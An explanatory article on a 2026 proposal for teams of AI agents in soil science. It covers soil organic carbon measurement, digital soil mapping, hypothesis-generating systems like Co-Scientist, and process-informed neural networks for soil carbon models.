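# The 2026 University of Sydney proposal for AI agents in soil science

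## The paper and the soil science behind it

Five soil scientists published *Enhancing soil science research with multi-agent artificial intelligence systems* in the journal Frontiers in Science on 21 May 2026. The lead author, Budiman Minasny, is professor of soil-landscape modelling at the University of Sydney, where the senior author, Alex McBratney, is professor of digital agriculture and soil science. Their co-authors are José Demattê of the University of São Paulo, Mercedes Román Dobarco of the NEIKER research institute in Spain, and Pete Smith, professor of soils and global change at the University of Aberdeen. They argue that teams of AI agents, guided by scientists, could speed up soil research, especially early work such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments. They expect the resulting knowledge to improve land management and help soils adapt to climate change.

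The article is a proposal with one illustrative demonstration. In the demonstration, the authors gave a multi-agent system scientific literature to review, and the system generated five hypotheses about how soils store carbon and what controls the amount, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *AI tools hold potential to enhance soil science for climate-resilient agriculture*. The authors also describe possible future uses, including digital soil twins, which are computer models of particular soils that researchers keep correcting with measurements.

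The authors helped develop the methods they now want to go beyond. McBratney and Minasny co-wrote the 2003 paper that gave digital soil mapping its usual formula. Six days after the new article appeared, the Royal Society announced McBratney's election as a Fellow. The University of Sydney's *Alex McBratney elected as Fellow of the Royal Society* (2026) credits him with foundational work in soil mapping and in pedometrics, the quantitative analysis of soil data.

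### Why soil is hard to study

Soil can change within a few steps. Wadoux and McBratney (2021) recall in *Digital soil science and beyond* that McBratney's early analysis of soil variation, published with Richard Webster in 1981, used 101 soil profiles along a two-kilometre line near Aberdeen, about one every 20 metres. Carbon can be very uneven even within one property. A case study in *Ultrahigh Dimensional Variable Selection for Interpolation of Point Referenced Spatial Data* used 60 readings of organic carbon from 137 hectares of native pasture near Armidale, New South Wales. Fifty-seven were below 2.55% and the other three were 3.08%, 5.01% and 5.13%, so a survey that missed those three spots would have missed the richest soil on the site.

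Soil also varies with depth, so a single surface reading gives little information about the metre below it. International Environmental Technology's *AI in soil science could create a new role* (2026) contrasts this with air and water, where monitoring networks can often rely on fairly clear sampling points.

Changes in organic carbon are also hard to detect over time, because they are usually slow and over a few years can be smaller than the error in estimating them. Tian, de Bruin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Soil Organic Carbon Changes Using Signal‐To‐Noise Analysis*, studied 10,204 European sites, most of which surveyors had sampled in 2009, 2015 and 2018. They trained models to predict the change in carbon and divided each predicted change by the model's uncertainty. A ratio above 1 means that the predicted change is larger than its uncertainty. At single sites the ratios were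 consistently low and the predictions were poor. Averaging over larger areas raised the ratio, which helps a national inventory somewhat but does little for a farmer who wants to know whether one field has gained carbon. Variation over short distances adds to the problem. The researchers accepted repeat samples up to 30 metres apart, so part of any difference between years may be due to the change in location.

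The causes of changes in soil carbon are also hard to separate. Plants supply carbon to the soil, and microbes break it down. Water affects both processes because plants need it to grow and it controls how much air reaches the microbes. Where soil stays waterlogged, decomposition is slow and peat can build up. A farmer may also change the crop, the tillage or the drainage. If carbon falls over a decade in which the weather and the farming both changed, the measurements alone will rarely show which was responsible. Tian and colleagues list land use and management among the information their kind of model still needs.

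### Soil organic carbon

Soil organic carbon (SOC) is the carbon in soil's organic matter, which includes plant remains, microbes, and the products of their decay. Soils contain about two-thirds of the organic carbon on land, according to *Baseline high-resolution maps of organic carbon content in Australian soils* (Wadoux, Román Dobarco and colleagues, 2023). Laboratories measure SOC in two main ways. The older Walkley–Black method oxidises the organic matter with dichromate and sulfuric acid, but the reaction is incomplete, so the total is only approximate. The other method is to burn the sample at high temperature and measure the carbon dioxide released. If the soil contains carbonate minerals, the laboratory has to allow for their inorganic carbon.

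Either method gives a concentration, the amount of carbon in a given mass of soil, in grams per kilogram or as a percentage (10 grams per kilogram is 1%). The SOC stock is the total mass of organic carbon under a given area down to a given depth, usually in tonnes per hectare. Calculating the stock from the concentration also requires the bulk density (the mass of dry soil in a given volume) and the share of the volume taken up by stones.

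In a stone-free soil with 20 grams of carbon per kilogram and a bulk density of 1.3 tonnes per cubic metre, the top 30 centimetres of one hectare contain 3,900 tonnes of soil and therefore 78 tonnes of carbon. If heavy machinery compacts the soil to 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre, the carbon stock to 30 centimetres rises to 90 tonnes, although the concentration is unchanged and nobody has added any carbon. Climate policy mostly needs stocks, but Tian and colleagues worked with concentration because repeated measurements of bulk density and stones are even scarcer than repeated measurements of concentration.

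### Digital soil mapping

Nobody can dig up a whole continent. Digital soil mapping fills the gaps between samples: researchers fit a statistical model to soil samples and environmental data, then use it to predict the soil where no one has sampled. The usual framework comes from McBratney, Mendonça Santos and Minasny's 2003 paper *On digital soil mapping*:

S = f(s, c, o, r, p, a, n) + e

Here S is the soil property or soil type at a given place, and f is whatever function the researchers fit. The seven letters in the brackets, which spell "scorpan", are the factors that help to predict S. The last term, e, is the error. Errors at neighbouring places tend to be alike, so researchers sometimes model e as well and use it to improve the map. The formula works for many properties besides carbon. For example, *Agriculture increases the bioavailability of silicon, a beneficial element for crop*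 uses it to map a form of silicon that crops can take up.

The map of Australian SOC by Wadoux and colleagues, including Minasny and McBratney, is a good example of the method. The team used 57 environmental variables, or covariates, each a map layer covering the whole country.

| Factor | Meaning | Examples from the Australian map |
|---|---|---|
| s | other properties of the soil | clay and sand content at the same depth |
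| c | climate | annual rainfall, aridity, temperature range |
| o | organisms, including plants and people | satellite estimates of green, dry and bare ground cover |
| r | relief | elevation, slope, a wetness index |
| p | parent material | natural radiation from potassium, thorium and uranium |
| a | age | a weathering index, grouped with parent material |
| n | position in space | no separate covariate |

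The team began with carbon measurements that government agencies and research institutions had collected from 1970 to 2020. They removed duplicates and implausible values, such as those above 30% carbon in temperate forests or 14% in rain-fed temperate pasture. Earlier surveyors had divided their profiles into layers of different thickness, so the team fitted each profile with a smooth curve that preserved the amount of carbon in each layer. They then read off values for six standard depths between the surface and two metres, which gave 90,025 measurements.

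Next they looked up the covariates at every sampling point and trained a quantile regression forest, which is a large set of decision trees, for each depth. To grow a tree, the algorithm splits the measurements into two groups, for example by whether annual rainfall is above a certain figure. It chooses the split that leaves the least variation in carbon within each group, then splits each group again until the groups are small. Each of the 250 trees starts from a different random resample of the data and considers only a few randomly chosen covariates at each split, so their errors differ.

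The map divides land into squares, 90 metres across in one version and 30 metres in the other. To predict the carbon in a new square, the team ran the square's covariates down every tree, and in each tree it landed in one of the small groups. The measured carbon values from all the groups it landed in form a distribution, which gives both an estimate and a range. The published range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so about nine in ten true values should fall inside it.

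To check the result, the team split the data at random into ten parts, trained the model on nine and predicted the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. One of their scores was the modelling efficiency coefficient:

MEC = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

In this formula, z is a measured value, ẑ is the prediction for it and z̄ is the average of all the measurements. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The maps had almost no overall bias, but their accuracy fell steeply in the deeper layers, perhaps because most of the covariates describe the climate, the plant cover and the shape of the land surface.

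A random forest averages past measurements, and the team expected it to underestimate carbon in the most carbon-rich soils. The map also pools fifty years of samples, so it can serve as a baseline for measuring later change but does not itself record change. The soil scientist Hans Jenny had earlier listed climate, organisms, relief, parent material and time as the factors that form soil, and the 2003 paper adapted that list for prediction. The function f is a statistical fit, so a random forest can use natural radiation to predict carbon very well without explaining why the two are related.

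### Soil spectroscopy

The second established use of machine learning is soil spectroscopy, which estimates soil properties from the light, usually visible and infrared, that a sample reflects or absorbs. A scan is quicker and cheaper than chemical analysis. According to Wadoux and McBratney, research began in the 1970s, and portable instruments followed in the 1990s.

A spectrometer shines light on the soil and records how much the soil reflects at each of hundreds or thousands of wavelengths. Organic matter, water and clay minerals each absorb some wavelengths more than others, so the resulting curve depends on what is in the sample. Because their effects overlap, no single wavelength gives the carbon content, and researchers need a calibration. They build it from samples that they have both scanned and measured for SOC in the laboratory. A collection of these paired measurements is called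 a spectral library, and a global one from 2016 contains 23,631 spectra.

The simplest calibration is a weighted sum:

estimated SOC = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is the absorption at one wavelength, and fitting chooses the weights b that bring the sum as close as possible to the laboratory values. Neighbouring wavelengths carry nearly the same information, which makes the individual weights unstable. Partial least squares regression is a common remedy. It first condenses the spectrum into a few combinations of wavelengths that track carbon closely, then fits the weights to those. The researchers then test the calibration on samples they left out of the fitting. If it does well, they can estimate a new sample's carbon from its spectrum without chemical analysis.

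The accuracy of the estimate depends on the spectral library used for calibration. A calibration from dry cropland soils may be badly wrong for peat. The estimate is normally a concentration, so calculating a stock still requires the bulk density. Spectroscopy is also used in mapping. Wadoux and colleagues note that an earlier set of Australian maps drew on more than 27,000 sites where the SOC value was either measured directly or estimated from a spectrum. Any error in this kind of calibration passes into the map.

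### Language models, agents and teams of agents

Wadoux's 2025 review found that AI in soil science was almost exclusively machine learning and was used mainly for prediction, according to the British Society of Soil Science's *EJSS Russell Review explores how AI will transform soil science*. The two leading applications were digital soil mapping and pedotransfer functions, which estimate a soil property that is hard to measure from others that are easy to measure. Wadoux and McBratney had already named a lack of new theory as one of the dangers of digital soil science in 2021.

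The new proposal relies on a different kind of AI, agents built on large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text, and it answers and reasons in language. An AI agent here is a software system that uses an LLM to plan steps towards a goal and can use tools such as a search engine or computer code. In *Are future soils increasingly controlled by artificial agents?*, the soil ecologist Rillig (2026) describes artificial agents as software that pursues a set goal largely on its own, and calls this "quite a step beyond chatbots". Minasny and colleagues use a more demanding definition, "autonomous, interactive software agents capable of perceptual processing, planning, and scientific reasoning".

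The Australian carbon map can illustrate the difference between a predictive model and an agent. The model only takes the rainfall, slope and other covariates of each square of land and returns a carbon estimate with a range. A researcher could ask an agent to find out why the map's errors are so large in a certain type of forest. The agent might search for studies of carbon in those soils, write code to compare the errors with rainfall and clay content, rerun the model without a suspect group of samples, and suggest where to dig next. It would use the predictive model as one of its tools. Its explanation might still be wrong. Cross-validation tests the map by comparing its estimates with measured carbon, but it would not test the explanation, which has no equivalent measurements to be compared with.

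A multi-agent system consists of several agents with different roles that pass work to one another and criticise it. In the soil example, one agent could collect the literature, a second propose explanations and a third look for faults in them. The authors' demonstration took a similar approach to soil carbon saturation, the hypothesis that a soil, or the part of it in which carbon binds to minerals, can hold only a limited amount of organic carbon. 科学网's *从土壤碳到气候适应，看多智能体AI如何加速土壤科学研究？* (2026), a Chinese announcement of an online seminar with the authors, describes agents in different research roles that sorted through the literature and proposed hypotheses. Experts then assessed the work, and AI agents acted as reviewers in a simulated peer review.

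## The authors' case for teams of AI agents

Minasny and his colleagues point out that many processes in a soil act on one another, while the AI that soil scientists now use mostly does one task at a time. They argue that agents could be better suited to studying soils because they can take in data, plan and reason within one system.

### Coupled soils and single-purpose models

Most soil scientists would accept the first premise. Several dry years, for example, may drive roots deeper and bring more carbon into the subsoil, but also slow decay. A researcher who studies the roots and the microbes separately can be right about each and still misjudge the change in carbon. The seminar notice from 科学网 describes the task as moving from recognising patterns to understanding mechanisms.

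There is also good evidence that machine learning in soil science handles isolated tasks. The Australian carbon map used six random forests to predict a single property. A review of the wider field, *What can artificial intelligence do for soil health in agriculture* (2026), looks for pairs of inputs and outputs that researchers have neglected. It suggests, for example, estimating heavy metals from mineral nitrogen, microbial biomass or the number of earthworms. Such a model could be useful, but it would still predict only one property.

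The premise is weaker as a description of soil science as a whole, because process-based models, which compute soil change from equations, already link water, plant growth and decay. The authors' contrast is with machine learning, so it does not show that soil scientists lack tools for coupled systems.

Their third premise is that agents can combine perception, planning and reasoning. Perception here means turning raw material, such as sensor readings or papers, into a form the agent can use. Planning means choosing and ordering the steps, and reasoning means drawing conclusions from the results. Minasny told FoodIngredientsFirst that the team had assessed its own system on all three.

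Other sciences provide more evidence that agents can carry out such chains of work. According to Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026), agents that plan, write and run code, and then improve on their own results are beginning to change how researchers model the Earth. The speakers also discussed where the agents still fall short. In chemistry, *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes Coscientist (separate from Google's similarly named system), which searches the literature, plans, runs code and designs experiments. These examples support the claim that one system can do several kinds of work in sequence. Reasoning correctly about something as complex as a drying soil is harder, and success in chemistry does not show that a system can do it.

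### What the agents would do

The article's abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reprints, proposes using agents to combine data from field sensors and remote sensing to create digital soil twins. The agents would also generate hypotheses, design experiments and simulate how a changing climate affects soil function.

The sensor role is difficult because soil data arrive at very different intervals. A moisture probe may take readings every hour and a satellite every few days, while a laboratory may measure carbon only once in several years. An agent would have to reconcile these records and notice problems such as a probe drifting out of calibration. Minasny hopes that better understanding will help land managers detect nutrient loss, water stress, compaction and erosion earlier. A farmer can check a compaction warning with a spade the same day, so errors in this role would be found much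 sooner than errors in a hypothesis about carbon storage.

Designing an experiment includes working out whether it can detect the expected effect. A common rule of thumb gives the number of plots needed for each treatment:

n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between plots and δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect. With this many plots, a real difference of size δ will be statistically significant about 80% of the time. If carbon stocks have a standard deviation of 10 tonnes per hectare between plots and a new cover crop is expected to add 4 tonnes, the trial needs about 100 plots with the crop and 100 without. An agent can do this calculation in seconds and look up a plausible σ in earlier studies. The scientist still decides whether to pay for 200 plots, look for a larger effect or drop the idea.

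The authors base their claim about speed on that division of labour. "Fast" work is preparation, such as gathering papers, listing possible explanations and drafting a design. "Slow" science is the thinking and testing that nobody can hurry. If agents take over the fast work, scientists will have more time for questions that require expert judgement.

The time this saves depends on how much of a project is preparation. Suppose a team spends six months on reading and design and then runs a five-year field trial. If agents cut the six months to one, the project takes 61 months instead of 66, a saving of about 8%. The trial still takes five years because agents don't speed up the roots and microbes in the soil. Agents could save far more time by helping the team choose a better trial, because a badly chosen one wastes all five years. That benefit depends on the quality of the agents' hypotheses,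 and many plausible but poor ones could slow the team down.

### How a system generates hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist is a well-documented example of a multi-agent system that generates hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) described it in *Nature* two days before the soil article appeared. In the study, all of Co-Scientist's agents ran on Gemini 2.0, a Google language model, and differed mainly in their instructions and tools. A supervisor agent assigns the tasks and the computing time. The soil scientists' system need not work the same way.

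As an invented example of how the steps fit together, suppose a ten-year trial on a clay soil compares ploughed plots with plots that the farmer stopped ploughing. The unploughed plots now have more carbon in the top 10 centimetres but less between 20 and 40 centimetres. A soil scientist enters the question, attaches the trial data and asks for explanations that the team could test at the site within two years. The system turns this request into a list of constraints and criteria for judging the answers.

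The first step is to retrieve what others have found. Co-Scientist's Generation agent searches the web, reads relevant articles and summarises them. It can also search a private collection, which could hold the trial's yield records and soil analyses.

The same agent then proposes hypotheses. One of its methods is to simulate a debate among experts, and another is to look for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they proved true. For the soil trial it might come up with these three:

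- The plough used to bury straw in the deeper layer, and the straw now rots at the surface.
- Soil that nobody loosens becomes denser, so fewer roots grow into the deeper layer.
- The deeper layer has lost no carbon, and the difference comes from the way the team took its samples.

The sampling explanation depends on a difference in bulk density. If the topsoil's bulk density is 1.2 tonnes per cubic metre in the ploughed plots and 1.4 in the unploughed plots, the top 20 centimetres of one hectare contain 2,400 and 2,800 tonnes of soil respectively. A sample that starts at 20 centimetres in an unploughed plot therefore lies beneath an extra 400 tonnes of soil per hectare, equal to about 3 centimetres of the ploughed soil. It comes from what used to be deeper soil, which usually contains less carbon.

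Next, the Reflection agent criticises the hypotheses as a peer reviewer would. It first does a quick review without searching the literature, to discard obviously flawed ideas, and then a full review with a literature search. In a more thorough check, it splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and judges each separately. The straw hypothesis assumes that the plough reached the deeper layer and that the farmer left the straw on the field. If the farm's records show that the farmer baled and sold the straw, the agent has to decide whether this invalidates the hypothesis or whether buried stubble could have had the same effect.

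A Ranking agent then compares the surviving hypotheses in pairs. For the leading ones it simulates a debate over several turns and picks a winner, and weaker ones get a single-turn comparison. A Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses so that the Ranking agent can match close rivals. The results feed into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which every hypothesis starts at 1,200. In the standard formula, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B is:

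E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. After the match, A's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. With K at 32, a common value in chess, a match between two new hypotheses rated 1,200 moves the winner to 1,216 and the loser to 1,184. If the winner then beats a hypothesis rated 1,300, it gains about 20 more points, because its predicted chance of winning was only 38%. The ratings rank the hypotheses, but even the top one may be wrong. A language model decides every match, so a well-argued but mistaken hypothesis can rise in the ranking.

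In the revision step, an Evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. For example, it might combine the straw and root explanations into one that predicts how much each contributes. The originals stay in place and the new versions compete with them, so a bad revision cannot displace a good idea. A Meta-review agent adds recurring criticisms to the other agents' instructions, without changing the underlying language model. If the unequal soil masses come up in several reviews, every later review will include a check for them.

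At the end, the scientist receives a ranked list of hypotheses and an overview with suggested experiments. The highest-ranked hypothesis is not always the best one to test first. Resampling the plots by equal soil mass might take a few days and could show that there is no loss to explain, so a sensible scientist would do that before spending a season washing roots out of soil cores.

Other systems divide the work differently. *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* describes AstroAgents, in which a planner gives each of several "scientist" agents a different part of the data. Another agent then removes duplicates and merges their hypotheses. In the ploughing trial, one agent could study the topsoil and another the subsoil. But this split might hide the connection between the two layers that explains the result.

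### How well Co-Scientist works

Gottweis and colleagues tested the parts of the system by removing or changing them, and web search gave the clearest gain. They gave the Reflection agent ideas that other researchers had already published, which should score low for novelty. The average score was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. A soil system without access to the literature could easily present a textbook explanation as a discovery.

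The critics' ability to recognise correct answers improved much less. The team measured this with a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, search raised the Reflection agent's score from 0.643 to 0.651. On a test set that the team had built, feedback from the Meta-review agent raised the score from 0.521 to 0.597. These scores are weak for a reviewer, so a favourable review from an agent is poor evidence that a hypothesis is true. The same design should do better with the far stronger models that have since replaced Gemini 2.0.

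Across 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, the Elo ratings kept rising as the system computed for longer, which means that later hypotheses won more debates before an AI judge. Human experts also ranked Co-Scientist's answers to 11 biomedical questions against those of three single models, from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. Four systems ranked at random would average 2.5, so its lead was small, and Gottweis and colleagues say that larger studies are needed to draw reliable conclusions.

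Laboratory tests are more convincing. The team asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of its thirty top-ranked candidates, and three of those five inhibited leukaemia cells in culture. In a harder test, the system had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. The experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited one type of leukaemia cell at about an eighteenth of the dose that affected the non-leukaemia control cells. Two other types of leukaemia cell were less sensitive to it than the control cells.

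The study also supports the authors' hope that AI agents can work quickly. For the leukaemia project, an expert spent less than an hour writing the request and about three hours choosing among the results. Scientists who took part said the system did work that would otherwise have taken them days or weeks.

Soil research lacks some of the conditions that helped the leukaemia work. The first leukaemia search drew on a fixed list of 2,300 approved drugs, and a cell culture can show within days whether a drug has any effect. Nobody has a comparable list of the possible causes of a change in soil carbon, and a field test may take years. Gottweis and colleagues also report that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and has access to few negative results. A soil trial may find no detectable change in carbon, and missing these results could make a farming practice look more effective than it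 is.

Google has since begun to turn the research system into a product. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced an experimental tool for individual researchers, Hypothesis Generation, and a preview version for organisations including Bayer Crop Science and the US National Laboratories. It states that most of the computing now goes into verifying hypotheses. The specialised databases it names are ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules, and UniProt, which covers proteins, so a soil scientist would have to supply soil data.

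### One agent or several

A single strong model with a search tool and a code interpreter could go through all the steps above by itself. It could list explanations for the carbon loss, criticise them and rank them in one long chain of reasoning. Co-Scientist's results do not show how much the division into agents adds, because it used much more computation than the single models it was compared with. Two of those models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were still competitive. Web search, which made a large difference to the novelty scores, would help a single agent too.

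A fair comparison between a single agent and a team has to give both the same amount of computing. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) did this by fixing the number of thinking tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces while it reasons. They tested four models on questions that require linking several facts in a row. A single agent received the whole token budget, while the agents in a team shared it. One team design had agents work through the question in sequence, another had them debate, and a third gave them roles such as fact extractor and sceptic.

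With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of the questions correctly on average, against 38.0% for the debate, 37.6% for the sequence and 36.5% for the separate roles. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 60% of one question set correctly as a single agent and 66% in both the debate and the sequence. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting works unevenly, which can favour designs that call the model several times. With 100 tokens, the debate was well ahead on average, but in their view that budget is too small for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, they report, the single agent was either the best or statistically level with the best.

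They also give a mathematical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that one agent passes to another. Because the agents write M from C, M cannot contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who has C could write the messages M and answer from them, so the best possible answer from C is at least as good as the best possible answer from M. In the ploughing trial, if an agent passes on only "carbon fell in the subsoil" and leaves out the bulk densities, the next agent can't discover that the loss may come from the sampling.

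The proof assumes that the single agent uses everything in C perfectly. Real models do not, especially when the material is long or full of distractions, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive in such cases. A literature search on soil carbon, for example, can turn up hundreds of papers. The inequality also covers only messages written from the same material. If one agent searches the literature on roots while another analyses the trial data, the team may take in more than a single agent could hold at once.

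Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the most optimistic case for teams in a review of AI in scientific discovery, published in *Collective Intelligence*. They report that systems with opposing agents explored a range of hypotheses nearly four times as diverse, and that separate critics found over four times as many ways for a hypothesis to fail. They argue that a model is poorly suited to criticise an idea it has just produced. The figures come from separate studies of different systems, and such ratios mean little unless the systems being compared had the same computing budget.

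Separate critics help most when they make different mistakes. If each of three critics has a 70% chance of spotting a flaw, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is 97%. If all three run on the same language model and tend to miss the same flaws, that chance may stay close to 70%. Agents can also pass errors to each other. Zhang and colleagues describe networks of 20 agents in which wrong information spread until the network's error rate was far above that of its individual members.

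Teams may become less useful as models improve. Tran and Kiela cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which the advantage of multi-agent systems shrank, and sometimes reversed, with stronger underlying models. Teams helped mainly with weaker models or harder tasks. Soil research may well count as a harder task, but neither the question sets nor the drug studies can show whether it does.

A soil research group could test at modest cost whether a team of agents produces better hypotheses than one strong model. It would give both the same papers, tools and token budget, then ask soil scientists to score the hypotheses without knowing which system produced them. Even if the scores were equal, a team might be easier to supervise, because its agents have to write down their proposals and objections for one another. A scientist who reads the exchange about the ploughing trial could see that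 one agent raised the problem of unequal soil masses and another dismissed it.

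## The case for AI built on soil processes and measurements

The agent systems described so far produce written hypotheses, which a language model usually judges. The ecologist Yiqi Luo, the computer scientist Carla Gomes, Feng Tao, Joshua Fan and their colleagues, most of them at Cornell University, instead use neural networks to estimate the rates in soil carbon equations from soil measurements. They think scientists already know many of the equations that govern soil carbon but know much less about the rates, which differ from place to place.

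The equations come from process-based models, which calculate how carbon enters a soil, changes form and leaves. Early models such as RothC and CENTURY divided the carbon into a few pools that each decay at a fixed rate. Newer ones such as MIMICS and Millennial also represent microbes and the binding of carbon to minerals. In *Soil carbon models, process realism, and AI* (2026), the soil carbon modellers RAVR and SLSL point out that this added realism requires much more data. Their own predictions for the Australian rangelands remained uncertain even with the second version of Millennial. They expect AI to help by estimating parameters that researchers can rarely observe directly.

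### A soil with one pool of carbon

The simplest process-based model treats all the organic carbon in a soil as a single pool:

dC/dt = I − kC

C is the carbon stock in tonnes per hectare, I is the carbon that plants add each year, and k is the fraction of the stock that decays each year. The change in the stock is therefore what enters minus what leaves. A larger stock loses more carbon, so the soil moves towards a steady state in which the loss equals the input:

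C = I / k

With an input of 2 tonnes per hectare a year and a decay rate (k) of 0.04, the stock settles at 50 tonnes per hectare. With a k of 0.05, it settles at 40, so a small difference in the decay rate reduces the stock by a fifth.

The soil approaches a new steady state slowly. If warming raises k from 0.04 to 0.05 in a soil that holds 50 tonnes, the soil at first loses 2.5 tonnes a year and gains 2. After ten years it still holds about 46 tonnes, and it takes about 14 years to get halfway to the new steady state of 40 tonnes.

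### How a network learns the decay rate

A researcher who knows the input and the stock at one site can calculate k there, but not at other sites. A neural network can learn to predict k from properties that researchers know almost everywhere, such as temperature, rainfall and clay content. The equation then converts the predicted k into a carbon stock, and the training algorithm compares this with the measured stock.

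Suppose the network predicts a k of 0.04 for a site where plants add 2 tonnes a year and the measured stock is 45 tonnes. The equation gives 50 tonnes, which is 5 too many. The slope of I/k with respect to k is −I/k², or −1,250 here, so raising k by 0.001 lowers the predicted stock by about 1.2 tonnes. The algorithm uses this slope to work out how to adjust each weight w in the network:

dL/dw = dL/dC × dC/dk × dk/dw

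L is the loss, a measure of the prediction error. The algorithm changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces L, then repeats this with other sites. All the sites share the same weights, so training favours patterns that hold widely, such as faster decay in warm, moist soils. The method requires a differentiable model, meaning the computer can calculate how a small change in the input to each step changes its output.

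The result is a process-informed neural network. Some networks of this kind only receive a penalty when they break the equations. The Cornell group instead calculates every prediction with the equations, so the carbon budget always balances. A random forest might predict the same 45 tonnes, but it would not provide a k, which a researcher can use to calculate what would happen if plants added 10% more carbon.

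### The Cornell model

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Biogeochemistry-Informed Neural Network (BINN v1.0) for improving accuracy of model prediction*, apply this method to a much larger set of equations, the soil carbon part of the Community Land Model version 5 (CLM5). It divides the soil into 20 layers down to eight metres, with seven pools in each layer: coarse wood, three kinds of litter, and soil carbon that decays quickly, slowly or very slowly. A single matrix equation covers all 140 pools:

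dX/dt = B·I − (A·ξ·K + V)·X

X is the list of 140 stocks, and B divides the plant input I among them. K contains the decay rates, and ξ adjusts them for temperature, water, oxygen and depth. A describes how decaying carbon passes from one pool to another, and V describes how carbon moves up and down. The steady state has the same form as I/k, with the whole bracket in the place of k:

X = (A·ξ·K + V)⁻¹·B·I

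BINN's neural network takes 60 environmental variables for each site and predicts 21 parameters of these equations, each within a range from earlier research. The team used 169,104 carbon measurements from 25,925 soil profiles across the contiguous United States. It randomly divided the profiles into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on others.

BINN's average efficiency score on the test profiles was 0.61, on the same scale as the score for the Australian carbon map, where 1 is perfect. Because the profiles were split at random, many test profiles had neighbours in the training data. The score measures how well BINN fills gaps within a well-sampled country, and BINN may do worse in a region without samples.

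The team compared BINN with PRODA, an earlier method that some of the same researchers developed. PRODA first searches for the best parameters at each site separately, in 70,000 steps of random trial and error, and then trains a neural network to predict them elsewhere. The two methods were about equally accurate, and their maps of five soil processes, such as baseline decay and vertical transport, had an average correlation of 0.86. This agreement is limited evidence that the maps are right, because both methods use CLM5 and the same data, and any error in those would affect both.

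BINN's reported efficiency gain of more than 50 times is in computing time. For 2,000 profiles on one personal computer, PRODA needed an estimated 577.7 hours and BINN 10.5, a 55-fold difference. The team ran PRODA's slow search at only ten sites and extrapolated the rest. An earlier version of BINN took 52.5 hours, so more efficient code accounts for a factor of five. The gain helps anyone who wants to refit the model often, but it does not make the predictions more accurate or shorten a field trial.

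Nobody knows the true parameters of a real soil, so the team also tested BINN on artificial data. They ran CLM5 with known parameters and trained BINN on the resulting carbon values. In the first test, BINN estimated only the five parameters that affect carbon most, and the team supplied the true values of the other 16. The average correlation between BINN's estimates and the true values was 0.88. When BINN estimated all 21, it still estimated the most influential ones well, but it put those with little effect on carbon near the middle of their allowed ranges. The tests show that BINN can find the most influential parameters when CLM5's equations are exactly right, as they are by design in artificial data.

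### Making the learned relationships visible

BINN estimates the decay rates, but its network has 74,793 adjustable values, and a scientist cannot easily see why it predicts fast decay at one site and slow decay at another. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)*, address this problem. In its simpler version, ScIReN calculates each parameter p as a sum of curves, one for each input:

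p = b + φ₁(temperature) + φ₂(clay) + …

Training sets the constant b and the shape of each curve φ, and a scientist can plot the curves. Extra terms in the loss favour smooth curves and push unnecessary ones towards zero. As in BINN, CLM5 then converts the parameters into carbon stocks.

The team used 1,018 US sites and ten inputs, including temperature, rainfall, clay content and plant growth. It held out whole blocks of land for testing, each two degrees of latitude by two of longitude, which is a harder test than BINN's random split. One experiment used artificial carbon values, for which the team knew the four underlying parameters, and the other used real measurements. The table gives the average R² on the test sites, where 1 is perfect.

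| Model | Artificial carbon | Hidden parameters | Real carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.933 | none estimated | 0.552 |
| Opaque neural network with CLM5 | 0.995 | 0.721 | 0.589 |
| Linear model with CLM5 | 0.979 | 0.087 | 0.552 |
| ScIReN | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.582 |

The linear model predicted the artificial carbon data very well, even though its parameters were almost entirely wrong. A good fit to measured carbon is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right rates. ScIReN estimated the parameters far better, but the experiment favored it because Fan and colleagues had created the true relationships by adding up curves of single inputs, the form ScIReN assumes. In real soils, inputs can interact, for example when warming speeds up decay only if the soil is moist.

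On real carbon data, the differences between the models were small compared with the variation between test rounds. The neural network alone had the lowest average absolute error, although its R² was lower than ScIReN's. With these data, the known equations made the model easier to interpret without clearly making it more accurate. The equations helped more in a separate experiment on simulated carbon dioxide emissions from an ecosystem. The team removed the hottest fifth of the training data to test whether the models could predict beyond it, as any model for a warming climate must. The neural network alone scored 0.946, and the more flexible version of ScIReN scored 0.961.

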